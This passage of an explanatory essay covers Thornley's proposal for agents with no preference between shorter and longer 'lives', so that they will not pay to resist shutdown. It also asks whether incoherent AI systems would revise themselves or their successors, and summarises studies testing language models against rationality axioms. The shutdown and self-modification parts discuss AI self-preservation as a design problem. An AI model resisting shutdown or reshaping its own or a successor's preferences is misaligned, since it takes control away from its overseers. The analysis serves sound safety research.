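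To get this result, Thornley needs a further condition, which he illustrates with an ice cream shop. A spin of a wheel determines which flavour a customer gets, and the customer has no preference between the flavours. If the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, the customer should refuse. Similarly, an agent with no preference between short and long lives won't give anything up to make one more likely than the other. This condition covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up. With additional conditions, Thornley derives that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment.

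Developers would train the agent by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, while preventing it from seeing or remembering the lengths it had chosen before. Thornley and his co-authors tried this on simple reinforcement learning agents and found that it worked well. Whether it would work on a highly capable system is a much harder question.

Thornley argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not fill them to protect itself from money pumps, because it can use resolute choice. Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, but he says this matters little to a designer, who needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and keep to it. If he is right, developers might have a practical reason to build an agent that gives weight to closed branches.

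### Whether an incoherent agent would change itself

An AI system might also be able to revise its own preferences or train a successor, but it might not make either coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a general pressure towards coherence that may often be too weak to matter. The pressure also affects only agents whose choices could frustrate their own preferences.

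An agent with incoherent preferences may see little reason to change them. Suppose it regards an apple as worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. It may pay $2 for an apple and then sell it for $1. It has lost a dollar, but it found each trade acceptable. To treat the loss as a decisive reason to change, it has to trust its preference for more money over the judgements that led to the trades.

Bales finds a similar problem with successors. An AI might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and train a successor with the same preferences except that it prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying for a worse result. Making the successor coherent therefore has a drawback by the original's own standards.

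Whether an agent would choose to remove its regret depends on what it minds. If the agent in the earlier calculation avoids 1B only because losing would bring a painful feeling, it would do well to delete the feeling and take 1B. But if it cares about the refusal itself, deleting that concern would lead it to take 1B, which it now considers worse than 1A. It would therefore have a reason to keep the concern, just as a person who values fairness has a reason not to take a pill that would make them stop caring about it.

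### Evidence from language models

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models satisfy the axioms, usually by asking them to choose between described options. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) summarises several of these tests. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility, though some had unappealing goals. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, but fewer when models reasoned more before answering. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) observed that models' cyclic preferences and inconsistent probabilities made them directly exploitable.

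These results give some support to the idea that models become more coherent as they become more capable, but the trend isn't uniform. On psychologists' questions about preferences, some larger and more advanced models have answered more like people, and so less like expected utility maximisers. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) examined ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found that they generally satisfied transitivity. The only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat and follow instructions.

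A high consistency score can also reflect an easy test. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods and looked for contradictions, such as choosing one bundle over another it could afford and later doing the reverse. On average, shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3% in the calculation removed the contradictions, a better result than people achieved in similar experiments. But with only two goods and fairly few budgets, contradictions had little chance to appear. Andrews proposes generating many more such problems and training models to avoid the contradictions. He stresses that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible goals.

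It isn't clear whose preferences a test of a language model measures. Andrews reports that telling a model to act as an expert, such as an economist, substantially reduced its consistency. He suggests testing one role at a time, since answers given in different roles needn't agree. A model could therefore pass every test in each role and still look incoherent to someone who combined the answers.

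Human-like answers are also hard to interpret. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports a large experiment based on prospect theory. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since overtaken by newer models. The paper suggests that the results may reflect human decision patterns that the models absorbed from language.

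*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it first lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, but people will pay only a modest sum to play. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may bid a similarly modest sum in the original game but switch to calculating when researchers change the game to find out how it decides.

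A model that makes Allais's choices may be repeating a common human answer. To test for regret, researchers could keep the odds the same and vary whether the rejected option was guaranteed, or whether the model would learn what that option paid. They could also ask the model how much it would pay to prevent an offer from being made.

Even then, the answers would show only what a model says about imaginary prizes. Researchers could better test its conduct by giving it a budget that it needs for a long task and letting it trade during the task. If it spent part of the budget to avoid an offer and then did worse at the task, they would have evidence of a preference that affects what it does. They would still have to find out whether it was avoiding regret or had made a mistake.
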